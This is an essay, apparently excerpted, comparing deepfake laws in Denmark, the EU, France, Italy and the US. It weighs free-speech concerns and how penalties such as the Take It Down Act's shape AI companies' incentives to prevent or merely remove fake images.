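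On October 8, 2026, Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without their consent. She hopes it will take effect at the turn of the year, according to Politiken's *Kulturminister vil forbyde deling af deepfakes* (2026). An earlier draft, which was to take effect on July 1, covered all natural persons, including foreigners.

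The protection in Denmark's bill would be automatic, according to World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill*. By contrast, World IP Review reported in the same month that Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, was turning to trademark law to curb misuse of her identity. Experts thought a trademark would give her only narrow protection, and applying for one would be an unusual step for someone who isn't famous, such as a town clerk.

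Stampe said somebody had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She also mentioned Karsten Hønge, a Danish politician whose likeness had appeared in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland. Hønge is hardly known abroad, and a global company's list of names would probably leave out people like him.

Having the right may be easier than enforcing it. Under the Danish proposal, infringement isn't a crime, and victims have to sue in civil court, according to Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*. They could also report a fake to a platform as illegal content for free. But the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the rules would apply only in Denmark, where large platforms would block the content, so a fake could stay up for viewers everywhere else.

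The bill also places these rights in copyright law. In *Copyright or personality rights?* (2026), Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro examine this approach critically. Other countries have used different laws. France, for example, made it a crime to spread an AI-generated imitation of someone without consent unless it is obviously artificial or labelled as such, according to the European Commission's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026).

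The European Parliament acted more directly in June 2026, five months after the Grok scandal, when it voted to ban the use of AI for sexualised deepfakes (Kammer (2026), in *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes*). A ban on the tool applies before anyone has made or reported a picture. Its effect on companies like xAI depends on whether it covers general-purpose generators that undress people when asked, as Grok did, or only apps made for that purpose.

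### Free speech

Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, brought the California case on the day the governor signed the two laws. Mendez accepted that deepfakes pose real risks to elections, but he called most of AB 2839 "a hammer instead of a scalpel". His concern extended beyond satire, because punishing deceptive political speech requires the government to decide which political speech is deceptive, and officials have an obvious interest in that decision.

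An exemption for satire doesn't fully solve this, because somebody still has to apply it. The Danish draft exempts satire, parody and criticism of those in power, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Stampe admitted that the line would be hard to draw and said the courts would decide, but a platform has to choose whether to leave the video up before a court rules.

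Platforms may well remove lawful content to avoid liability under the NO FAKES Act. NetChoice, a technology industry group, argues that the bill would give them a financial incentive to do so. Leaving up the wrong video could cost a platform $750,000, while removing a lawful joke would cost it nothing. The bill exempts parody, news and documentaries and lets users challenge a removal, but a successful challenge can come too late, as when a political cartoon is restored after the election. Senators from both parties raised free-speech concerns before the committee vote. YouTube and TikTok, which would have to comply, support the bill.

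These arguments are much weaker against a ban on fake nudes, which add little to political debate. But even for fake nudes, 48 hours is a short time to check whether a report was made in good faith.

Critics of these laws often suggest answering a fake with the truth. Chris McIsaac of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told the Arizona Capitol Times that campaigns should learn to counter false claims quickly and let voters decide. This is good advice for a governor with a press office, but much worse for somebody like Eric Eiswert, the Maryland principal, whose denial the police took months to back. Fewer people will hear a less prominent person's denial or have reason to believe it.

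### What the laws reward

Most of these laws give companies more reason to answer complaints than to prevent fakes. Suppose a company's generator makes 100,000 fake nudes, all of which appear on the company's own platform, and victims report 1,000 of them. If the company removes 990 on time, its maximum penalty under the Take It Down Act's platform rules is 10 × $53,088, or about $531,000. That is roughly $5 for each fake it made. If it removes all 1,000 on time, it owes nothing. (The numbers of fakes and reports are invented.)

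The removal duty still gives some companies a reason to build a better safeguard. X and Meta run both generators and social networks, so preventing fakes leaves them fewer to review. A company that runs only a generator doesn't have this reason, because the reports go to the platforms where its users post.

Large damages would give AI companies a stronger incentive to prevent impersonation, but not to protect everyone equally. If a company expects lawsuits mainly from people who can afford them, its cheapest defence is to block those people's names and faces first. Election laws would have a similar effect if they applied to AI companies. A rule that protected only candidates, and only for a month, would encourage a company to block a short list of names, which it could drop after the vote.

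Public enforcement reduces this bias, since the FTC or a state attorney general can act for people who could never afford to sue. Virginia's and Oregon's lawsuits over Grok also target its safeguards, not just individual pictures, so a win could force a change that helps people who never complained.

A ban on the tool gives a company the clearest reason to protect everyone. The company can't know in advance whose photograph a user will upload, so to comply it has to block the banned use for every target. The European Parliament chose to ban tools that make sexualised images, which are the easiest kind to block this way. Neither that ban nor the Take It Down Act would stop a generator from making a fake image of a county clerk taking a bribe.
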